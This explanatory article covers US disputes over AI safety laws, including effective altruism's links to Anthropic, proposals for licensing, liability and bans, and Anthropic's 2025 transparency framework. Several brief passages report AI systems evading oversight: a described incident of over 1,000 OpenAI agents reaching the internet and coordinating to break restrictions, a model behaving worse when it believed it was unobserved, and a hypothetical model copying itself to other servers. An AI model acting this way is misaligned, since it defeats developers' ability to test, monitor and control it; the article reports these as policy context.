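# Disagreements over AI regulation between safety advocates and labs linked to effective altruism

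## Effective altruism, Anthropic and the groups that campaign for AI safety laws

Since about 2023, US lawmakers have debated laws to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over an AI system. Advocacy groups, most of them small nonprofits, have pressed for such laws, and so has Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021. The groups and the company have often wanted different laws, but many of the people involved came to the subject through the same philanthropic movement, effective altruism, and some of the same donors supported both. Such ties are unusual between an industry and the people who want to regulate it.

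### Effective altruism and the fear of an AI catastrophe

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines it as a philosophy that encourages people to combine compassion with "evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help others", as quoted in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), an attack on the movement.

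In its early years the movement mostly compared charities. GiveWell, one of its best-known organisations, recommends charities according to how much good a donation is likely to do. In 2010 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that worked to prevent tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, so he leaned towards the tuberculosis group, though he later changed his mind. Shultz finds this kind of arithmetic alienating. Effective altruists reply that every donor makes such a choice, since money given to one charity cannot go to another, and that it is better to make it openly.

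Many of them came to AI through similar arithmetic. Effective altruists rank a cause highly when the problem is large, few people are working on it and extra effort could make a difference. Human extinction is about as large as a problem can be. If a project lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Many effective altruists also count future people, a view called longtermism, which makes the figure far higher.

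Effective altruists who worry about human extinction tend to focus on AI rather than, say, asteroids because they think AI is the more likely cause. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped to start the movement, roughly estimated the chance that AI with the wrong goals destroys humanity's future within a century at one in ten, and the chance that an asteroid or comet does so at one in a million. The worry is that an AI system more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody has a reliable way to check or correct those goals beforehand. Malicious users are a further worry, since a capable model could help someone to build a biological weapon. Ord's numbers are judgements that no record of past cases supports, but someone who thinks the AI risk is a hundred times smaller than Ord does would still rank it well above asteroids.

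People who believe AI is dangerous disagree about what to do. The CNN reporter Allison Morrow, whom Shultz quotes, describes one view, that if a catastrophe is possible, it matters that the "good guys" control the technology. People who hold this view have a reason to found or join an AI company. Others conclude from the same risk that governments must restrain every AI company, including the well-meaning ones.

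### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Anthropic is often called EA-linked, meaning that its founders, staff and early investors have documented ties to the movement. Dario Amodei's involvement goes back to 2008, according to a New York Times investigation that Shultz cites. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another future co-founder, discussing which charitable causes do the most good on a car journey when they were doctoral students. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic that January to help develop its safety strategy. The early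 investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism has also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint Anthropic directors.

The company's leaders keep their distance from the label. In 2023 Dario Amodei said on a New York Times podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology and thought it a bit outdated. She later compared the relationship to sharing parts of a political ideology without having a party affiliation. Shultz considers all this evasive, and so do some effective altruists. The leaders have an obvious motive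 for avoiding the label, since Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, committed one of the largest frauds in American history. But the label can also mislead, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and large venture capital firms are among Anthropic's biggest investors, and some of Anthropic's harshest critics are themselves effective altruists. The ties help explain why Anthropic's founders worry about catastrophe, but nobody can tell from them which laws the company will support.

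OpenAI and Google DeepMind are sometimes linked to effective altruism too, with less reason. The movement's largest funder granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board. In November 2023 two directors with EA ties were among the four who voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Many people in the industry blamed the movement, although the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it. Altman returned within days and both directors left. DeepMind's link is older and looser. Tallinn was an early investor there too, and its co-founder Shane Legg was warning about the dangers of advanced AI before effective altruism had a name. Neither company's positions on legislation have been as close to those of the safety groups as Anthropic's have, so the arguments about EA and regulation are mostly about Anthropic.

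### The advocacy groups and their money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is the movement's largest funder of AI safety work. It said that its mission stayed the same when its name changed (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). According to AsiaOne, it has given more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal rights, AI safety and the EA community. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

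The table lists the groups that come up most often in the disputes over legislation. "EA-funded" means that a substantial part of a group's known money came from Coefficient Giving or another funder within the movement. The funding record is incomplete because US tax law lets many lobbying nonprofits keep their donors' names private.

| Group | What it campaigns for | EA-funded? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Legal safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, at least indirectly: its sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023 |
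| Encode | State and federal AI laws, including protection for children and for whistleblowers | Not mainly: early grants came from technology and youth funders outside the movement |
| Secure AI Project | State laws that make frontier developers publish and follow safety plans | Unclear: a co-founder, Nick Beckstead, used to work at Open Philanthropy, but its donors are less well documented |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal safety rules with support from both parties | Partly: EA-linked donors are among its backers |
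| Future of Life Institute | Licensing of powerful models and a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people | No: its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Elon Musk was an early donor |
| Center for AI Policy | A federal regulator with power to license frontier models | Not by Coefficient Giving: it relied on private donors and ran out of money in 2025 |
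| PauseAI | An international pause on training more powerful models | Not by Coefficient Giving: it relies mostly on individuals, some of them effective altruists |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence | Formerly: Open Philanthropy gave it about $14 million between 2016 and 2020, and cryptocurrency donors have also given large sums |

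These groups want different things. Some draft bills and negotiate individual clauses with legislators and companies, as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did when they co-sponsored SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. The third co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, was a progressive group from outside the movement that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster. PauseAI and MIRI think nobody should be building the systems that Anthropic is trying to build, so they see a law that makes Anthropic build them more carefully as a small gain at best.

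The groups with the most far-reaching demands now get little or nothing from Coefficient Giving. Some critics take this as a sign that donors with ties to Anthropic have steered the movement towards milder laws. An equally plausible explanation is that the funder doubts that licensing or a global halt can be won and prefers to spend its money elsewhere. The list of grant recipients is consistent with both explanations.

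### What the two sides agree on, and what divides them

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Altman and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all signed it. Anthropic and most of the advocacy groups also think that companies' voluntary promises will not be enough in the long run. They want rules to cover only the few largest developers, and they want those developers to tell the public how they test for catastrophic risks. They have opposed attempts in Washington to bar states from regulating AI while Congress sets no national rules of its own.

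They disagree about how much the law should require, how soon, and who should decide. A light law would require developers to write and publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents, while a heavy one would forbid them to train or release certain models until a regulator gave permission. The many possible laws in between differ in who judges whether a precaution is good enough: the company, an outside evaluator, a government agency, or a court after something has gone wrong.

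Timing matters so much because the science of testing AI systems is young. Anthropic has argued that writing detailed safety requirements into law too early may lock in the wrong ones, and that it is better to start with disclosure and add duties as the tests improve. The advocates answer that a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident first as a warning, and that a company with billions of dollars at stake should not judge its own precautions. The two sides also disagree about whether a modest law is more likely to lead to a stronger one or to satisfy legislators and leave little demand for anything more. Anthropic and some of the groups have changed their answers to these questions since 2024.

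Anthropic's position carries weight with legislators because the company usually asks for less regulation than the safety organisations and more than the rest of the industry, as the policy writer Anton Leicht notes in *Anthropic Against Itself*. Its support can protect a bill, since rules that a leading developer accepts are hard to dismiss as an attack on the technology. The advocates have reason to want that support and to fear its absence, because a bill that even Anthropic opposes is easy to portray as extreme. Leicht doubts that the company can keep this middle position. He expects AI laws to pass increasingly as one side's victory over the other, which would make the approval of a company between the two count for less.

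### How a bill becomes law in the United States

Most of the bills in these disputes began in state legislatures, which follow broadly similar procedures. A legislator introduces a bill. In California this legislator is called the bill's "author", and the outside groups that propose or champion it are its "sponsors". Committees then hold hearings and amend the text. Companies and advocates do most of their bargaining at this stage, often through letters that offer support in exchange for particular changes. Both chambers must pass the same version before the governor signs or vetoes it. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so for more than four decades, so a veto is final in practice.

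A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate before going to the president. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome determined opposition, which is one reason Congress has moved more slowly on AI than the states have. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also decide in advance how much states may regulate, a power known as preemption. It can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Until Congress acts, a single large state's law can have a national effect, because major AI developers are unlikely to give up their customers in California or New York to avoid it.

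## Licensing and liability, the safety advocates' proposals

Safety advocates have two main proposals for making AI developers more careful. Licensing would require developers to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing certain models. Liability would make them pay for the harm their models cause. Many advocates want some of each, while others think neither would be enough and want governments to stop the most advanced work.

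### How licensing would work

Licensing once had support inside the industry. OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills by the think tank CSIS. The Center for AI Policy made one of the most detailed American proposals, a complete model bill published in April 2024 for members of Congress to borrow from. The AI blogger Zvi went through it section by section in *RTFB*.

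Under the bill, an AI system that took fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train would count as low-concern and face no restrictions. Computation is a crude guide to how dangerous a model will be, but a developer knows it before training begins, when there is nothing yet to test. Above the threshold, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have to stop training and apply for permission to continue. Zvi thought the 10²⁴ threshold was too low. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times that many operations to train.

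A model would count as high-concern if it had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk or if it was close to the frontier of AI development. Its developer would need four separate permits, for the hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and for deployment. Each permit would cover a particular model or set of chips, so a substantial change would require a new application. Developers of specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form less than two pages long.

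The developer would have to supply the evidence of safety. To get a training permit, it would state the maximum capabilities it intended the model to have, explain why they would be safe, and offer a theory predicting how those capabilities would develop during training. It would also need a plan for what to do if the predictions failed, up to a complete halt. To get a deployment permit, it would need evidence that the model behaved as intended under plausible conditions, and a plan to monitor the model and shut it down if necessary. The regulator could also demand outside audits or liability insurance.

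A randomly selected panel of three officials, with help from private technical evaluators, would then score the application within 60 days. The panel could approve it, reject it or attach conditions. A rejected developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Zvi thinks this gets the appeals backwards. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but here approving a dangerous model would be worse.

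The proposal would also let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, suspend permits, seize model weights and halt frontier development. Anyone who trained a model after the agency rejected their application could go to prison for 10 to 25 years.

A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower version. It would exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, and it would rely more on outside experts. Independent auditors would have to certify that a model had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office would review the audits and could require further safeguards before it issued a deployment permit.

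A Senate bill from the same year, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to take part in testing but would not require a licence. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the summary on Congress Docket, and would set up a testing programme for them in the Department of Energy. The bill does not make deployment depend on passing the tests. Its text on Congress.wiki includes a fine of at least $1 million for each day a developer deploys a model without complying.

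### Objections to licensing

Regulators may not know enough to decide which models to permit. Nobody has a reliable test of whether an advanced model is safe, so officials would be scoring plans and theories. Zvi, who supports most of the 2024 bill's aims, worries that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what score it would need for a permit. To address these problems, the bill would let the agency update its criteria every year and pay many of its staff well above normal government rates.

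Other proposals would move the judgement to specialists outside government. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would license evaluators instead of models, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Each of the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report any imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours so that officials could consider an emergency order. Specialists would probably know more than officials, but they too would lack established tests. Advocates can reply that developers should wait to release a model if nobody can tell whether it is safe, but this will mostly persuade people who already think the danger is considerable.

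Licensing may also help the companies that are already ahead. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over more revenue than a small one. The 2024 bill would let officials consider an applicant's resources and reputation, and Zvi points out that an administration could use this discretion to lock out newcomers or refuse a permit to someone it disliked, such as Elon Musk. The bill offers some protection against favouritism by barring anyone who worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years from senior posts in the agency. The later $1 billion exemption would spare nearly all start-ups, but it would not help a company that wanted to challenge the leaders by training its own frontier model.

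Companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download could lose the most under the bill. They cannot monitor a model or shut it down after release, so a high-concern model with public weights could hardly meet the bill's standards. Zvi thinks any serious law would have this effect. People who value open models because they keep AI out of the control of a few companies can reasonably see this as a major drawback.

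The objection about delay is harder for the advocates to answer. Developers update their models often, and each substantial change could start another 60-day review. The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet the deadline. The short form would help with specialised systems but not with the general-purpose models that are the bill's main concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. A regulator that supervised a company's safety practices as a whole would not need to approve each release, but it might miss a dangerous one.

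Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would require government permission before speech. No American court has ruled on a licensing law for AI models, because no such law exists.

Something similar to licensing exists in practice, however. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the more moderate safety groups, also complains in an August policy framework that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). This gives critics of licensing a real example of the discretion they fear.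 It also weakens their case against a statute, which would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal.

### How liability would work

Under ordinary American negligence law, people harmed by a product or activity can recover damages if they prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as blasting with explosives, the defendant must pay even if it was careful, but the people harmed still have to prove causation.

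Liability is appealing because the government does not have to know which precautions work. The developer usually knows the most about its model, and if it expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to look for ways to prevent them. Strict liability also gives it a reason to consider whether a risky model is worth building at all, since it would pay even for accidents that happen despite every reasonable precaution.

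Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the best-known advocate of this approach. His post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in current law: claimants have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Weil wants strict liability for harm from advanced AI. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill also included it, and California's SB 1047 had narrower liability clauses.

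### A precaution that liability would not induce

A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its new model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. A $50 million precaution would halve that chance, to 0.05%.

The precaution would cost $50 million and cut society's expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, a benefit ten times its cost. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so under strict liability its expected payments would fall only from $10 million to $5 million. A company that cared only about money would not spend $50 million to save $5 million. A negligence rule would not help much, because even if a court excused the developer entirely for having taken the precaution, the saving would rise only to $10 million.

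A richer company would have more to lose, and one with assets of $100 billion would break even on the precaution. Anthropic's stock market value is well above that, but a company's share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when the victims needed the money. Even if the price held, a $100 billion company would refuse any equally effective precaution costing more than $50 million, although society would gain from one costing almost $500 million.

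Compulsory insurance could close the gap. If the law required cover for the whole $1 trillion, and insurers charged a premium equal to the expected payout, the precaution would cut the premium by about $500 million, so the developer would take it. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the model. But no insurer could pay $1 trillion. A requirement of $20 billion would be more realistic, since the insurance pool for American nuclear power is about $16 billion. The developer would then save only $15 million in premiums and liability combined, and the precaution would not pay for itself until the required cover reached about $90 billion on top of the company's own assets. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that Weil favours requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

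Weil's most original proposal addresses harm that no insurer could cover. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts should award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for small accidents that could have been much worse. The developer would then pay for risking a catastrophe before one happened, because afterwards it might have no money and there might be no courts to collect it. Weil would also like legislation to put part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

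Suppose the same model has a 20% chance of copying itself onto another company's servers and doing $10 million of damage before engineers stop it. The expected harm from the catastrophe that the developer could never pay for is about $1 billion. Because the smaller accident has only a one in five chance of happening, a court would have to charge the developer about $5 billion in punitive damages after it to cover that expected harm, and the developer could pay that amount. If the precaution halved the chances of both the small accident and the catastrophe, it would save the developer about $500 million in expected damages, so the company's interest in taking it would roughly match society's.

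Licensing would work more directly. A regulator could make the $50 million precaution a condition of releasing the model, and the developer would comply as long as it expected to earn more than that, whatever its assets. But the regulator would have to know that the precaution existed and worked, and the review would also cost money. If delay cost the developer and its customers $7.5 million a day, a 60-day review would use up the whole net benefit.

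### Objections to liability

Causation is often hard to prove. If a terrorist group used a chatbot while developing a pathogen, its victims would have to show that the chatbot made a difference, even though the group also had textbooks and a search engine. The chatbot's developer would hold most of the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that this lack of openness makes it difficult to check developers' safety claims and to establish who is liable. It proposes detailed safety documentation, drawing on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. Disclosure laws could make lawsuits more effective by letting claimants compare what a developer did with what it had promised.

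Weil's model of punitive damages raises a further problem, because courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil replies in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, that state courts and legislatures both have the power to change this rule. The Supreme Court may be a bigger obstacle. It said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 500 times the compensation. But ten years earlier the Court had upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. A lawyer could cite that earlier ruling in support of Weil's approach, but a developer would have good grounds to appeal.

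Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. If one expert witness put the chance at 0.1% and another at 0.01%, an award based on the second estimate would be a tenth of one based on the first. Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" and hopes technical researchers will help. Making the estimate seems at least as hard as making the judgement a licensing panel would face, and a jury would probably be less qualified than the panel.

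A commenter on Weil's post had a different worry: developers would learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, such a developer would still save $500 million, while society would gain almost nothing. Weil accepts this danger and proposes in reply that large punitive damages be awarded only where measures that prevent the small harm would also tend to prevent the large one.

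The scheme also depends on small accidents happening. If the chance of one were 1% instead of 20%, the court would need to award about $100 billion, and the developer could not pay. In a separate post for LawAI, Weil concedes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. Weil adds that a leading lab's progress may push its rivals to hurry and take less care, and that no court would hold the leading lab responsible for what they then did. Weil therefore thinks other policies have to fill these gaps, and advocates of licensing think most of the danger lies in them.

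### Proposals for a pause or a ban

Some advocates, including the Secure AI Project, are content to start with much less than licensing. The state laws they back overlap with the disclosure rules that Anthropic proposed in 2025. This approach has had more success in legislatures. CSIS found that states had enacted modest bills resembling existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones had failed.

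ControlAI, a nonprofit, is towards the other end. It wants a regulator to license frontier developers under a three-tier system and to prohibit some capabilities outright. The American version of its plan would forbid any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. In Britain, the group drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

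The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill shows how easily a licensing scheme can turn into a ban. For the bill's top category, "extremely high-concern" systems, the new agency would have to consider, among other things, whether there was a mathematical proof that the system was safe. Zvi doubts that any developer could currently meet these conditions, and he thinks that is a good thing.

Calls for a pause go back to an open letter of March 2023, which asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A later statement, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be safe and "strong public buy-in". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited both in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium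 Act Section by Section* (2026), their plan to halt construction of new AI data centres.

In September 2026 Sanders went further, proposing *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* with Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

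Besides permanently banning some systems, the bill would immediately pause advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. A licensing regime would then cover the systems not permanently banned. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell them, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

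The sponsors mainly argue that developers are already losing control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sen. Sanders's office, describes a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Sanders's office adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses them of racing on instead.

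The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that frontier labs are already developing, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out. Legislators often ban a dangerous thing by listing its features, as Congress did with assault weapons in 1994, but the list has to separate the dangerous cases from the ordinary ones, and this one does not seem to. Someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous may not consider that a defect.

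Even some groups that campaign about superintelligence withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China.

Many people in the industry object that an American pause would let other countries catch up. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would begin without waiting for either. By contrast, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, and Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data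 Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Sanders's office.

By November Casar was also suggesting a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might vote for it. Such a bill would cover less, but it might still affect much of the labs' everyday work. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

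## Targeted transparency, Anthropic's proposal of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic proposed a law that would require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and test results, but would let them decide what the plans contained. This would be much lighter regulation than licensing or strict liability. Policy writers call the approach targeted transparency because it applies only to a few large companies.

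Dario Amodei argued for targeted transparency in a New York Times essay in June 2025, while the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that Amodei wanted a national transparency standard instead, which would help Congress decide whether to do more. A month later, Anthropic published a two-page outline that a legislature could turn into a bill.

### What the framework would require

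Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would cover companies that pass some combination of thresholds for computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, but it contains no figures. In an accompanying post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company said it had internally discussed thresholds such as annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year.

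Each covered company would have to write and follow a safety plan, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework. The plan would explain how the company assesses and reduces two kinds of catastrophic risk: the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk of significant harm from a model that acts on its own, against the intentions of both its developer and its users. The company would also have to name an officer responsible for the plan and explain how it could change the plan. Before releasing a frontier model, it would have to confirm that it had put the plan into practice.

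The company would post the plan on its website and certify publicly that it was complying with it. It would publish a system card, a document summarising a model's tests, results and safeguards, whenever it released a new model or added a substantial new capability to an existing one. It could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and details that would endanger the public or the model's security, but would have to identify each redaction and briefly justify it.

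Two provisions of the framework would help whistleblowers. The plan would have to describe how employees could raise concerns and how the company would protect them from retaliation. The law would also forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. Anthropic explains that this ban would allow existing whistleblower protections to apply, since many of them cover only employees who report a breach of the law. Without the ban, an employee who revealed that the company had skipped a promised test might not be reporting a breach, and so might not be protected.

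An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the company would first have 30 days to correct them. Anthropic did not suggest an amount for the penalties. The amount matters because a fine that would ruin a start-up may be trivial to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

The framework would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, meet a minimum safety standard, or pay for harm. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to a draft of the similar California bill that became law in September 2025, explains that the state could sue a developer for failing to publish a plan or for breaking it, but the bill would give nobody a new right to sue if an honest developer's model caused a catastrophe. Unlike the California law, Anthropic's outline does not require companies to report serious incidents to the government.

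### A developer with a poor safety plan

Suppose a developer called Acme earns $2 billion a year and has a new model that is good at chemistry. In its safety plan, Acme promises that two employees will spend an afternoon asking the model for help with weapons, and that they will add a filter if the answers worry them. They will also ask the model about its intentions, to find out whether it might act against Acme's wishes. Acme names a responsible officer, sets up a whistleblower hotline and covers every other topic on Anthropic's list. It then does everything it promised, publishes a truthful system card and releases the model. Six months later, a small group uses the model's advice to make a nerve agent and kills 40 people.

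Acme would probably have complied with the framework. An attorney general could argue that such a thin plan does not really address the "unreasonable" risks mentioned in Anthropic's outline, but the outline does not specify how good a plan must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same complaint about the California law, under which a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The company could also drop an earlier commitment by publishing a new policy.

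A more careful company might face more legal risk than Acme. If it promised ten weeks of testing and did nine, it would have broken its plan, while Acme kept its promise to test for an afternoon. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend promising little.

Publicity works in the other direction, because chemists could read Acme's plan as soon as it appeared, compare it with other developers' plans and tell journalists how bad it was. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) describes the theory behind such laws, which is that customers, investors and concern for reputation will discipline a company once the facts are public. The article expresses doubt that this will be enough for AI. Customers in particular seem unlikely to do much. Someone who reads a nutrition label is protecting their own health, but a business that uses Acme's model to answer customers'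 emails is unlikely to be among the victims if someone else uses the model to make a nerve agent, so it has little reason to pay more for a safer one.

Licensing and liability would give the state different powers over Acme. The table compares simple versions of the three laws, though a real statute could combine them.

| What happens | What the state could do under a transparency law | Under a licensing law | Under a liability law |
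|---|---|---|---|
| Acme publishes its poor plan | Nothing, if the plan covers the required topics | Refuse a permit, or demand better tests first | Nothing |
| Acme follows the plan and releases the model | Nothing | Stop the release if Acme has no permit | Nothing, though the prospect of damages may make Acme more careful |
| Acme skips the promised test and lies about it | Seek a civil penalty if Acme does not put things right within 30 days | Suspend the permit or punish Acme for the false application | Nothing, unless harm follows |
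| The group kills 40 people | Nothing about the deaths themselves | Suspend the permit, and punish Acme if it broke a condition | Make Acme pay, through the courts, if the victims' families prove their case |

Only the licensing law would let the state act on the bad plan before anyone died, if the regulator recognised it as bad. Under a transparency law, the families could still sue Acme for ordinary negligence, using the published plan as evidence.

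### How transparency differs from auditing

Transparency rules and audits both produce safety reports, but under a transparency rule the developer publishes its own account of what it has done, while in an audit an outside body checks that account or examines the models itself. A listed company's annual accounts involve both, because the company writes them and an independent accountant inspects them. Anthropic's 2025 framework relied on self-certification and included no independent check.

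"Audit" can also mean different things. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 Michigan bill would have required large developers to commission a yearly audit of whether they were following their own safety plans. Acme would easily pass that audit but fail one that assessed whether its plan was any good. Assessing the plan would require a standard for good plans, which Anthropic thought nobody could yet write.

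In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that transparency is necessary but often insufficient unless companies' claims can be verified. They point out that a developer can disclose only what it knows. Outside evaluation can draw on many more people, with more varied expertise and no commercial interest in a favourable result.

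An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so it may not be independent. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers the risks of this arrangement and the alternatives. An auditor also cannot stop a release unless the law gives it that power. Without that power, if an auditor called Acme's plan worthless, Acme could publish the verdict and still release the model.

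### The case for starting with disclosure

Anthropic's argument begins with the weakness of existing tests. In July 2025 Anthropic expected that agreeing on safety standards and evaluation methods could take months to years, and Bommasani and colleagues had just concluded that there was no rigorous science of AI evaluation. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and that when researchers altered a model's internal beliefs so that it thought it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. A law that let companies release any model that passed such tests might let them release a dangerous one.

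Advocates of stronger laws can reply that disclosure does not stop a careless developer. If the tests are unreliable, the results in Acme's system card are unreliable too, and Acme still decides whether to release the model. A legislature can also require reasonable care without naming any test. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to have reasonable safeguards and prohibited them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that rule, a court could find Acme's afternoon of testing inadequate. It would have more trouble judging a plan that competent experts disagreed about, and they are more likely to disagree about the leading labs' plans.

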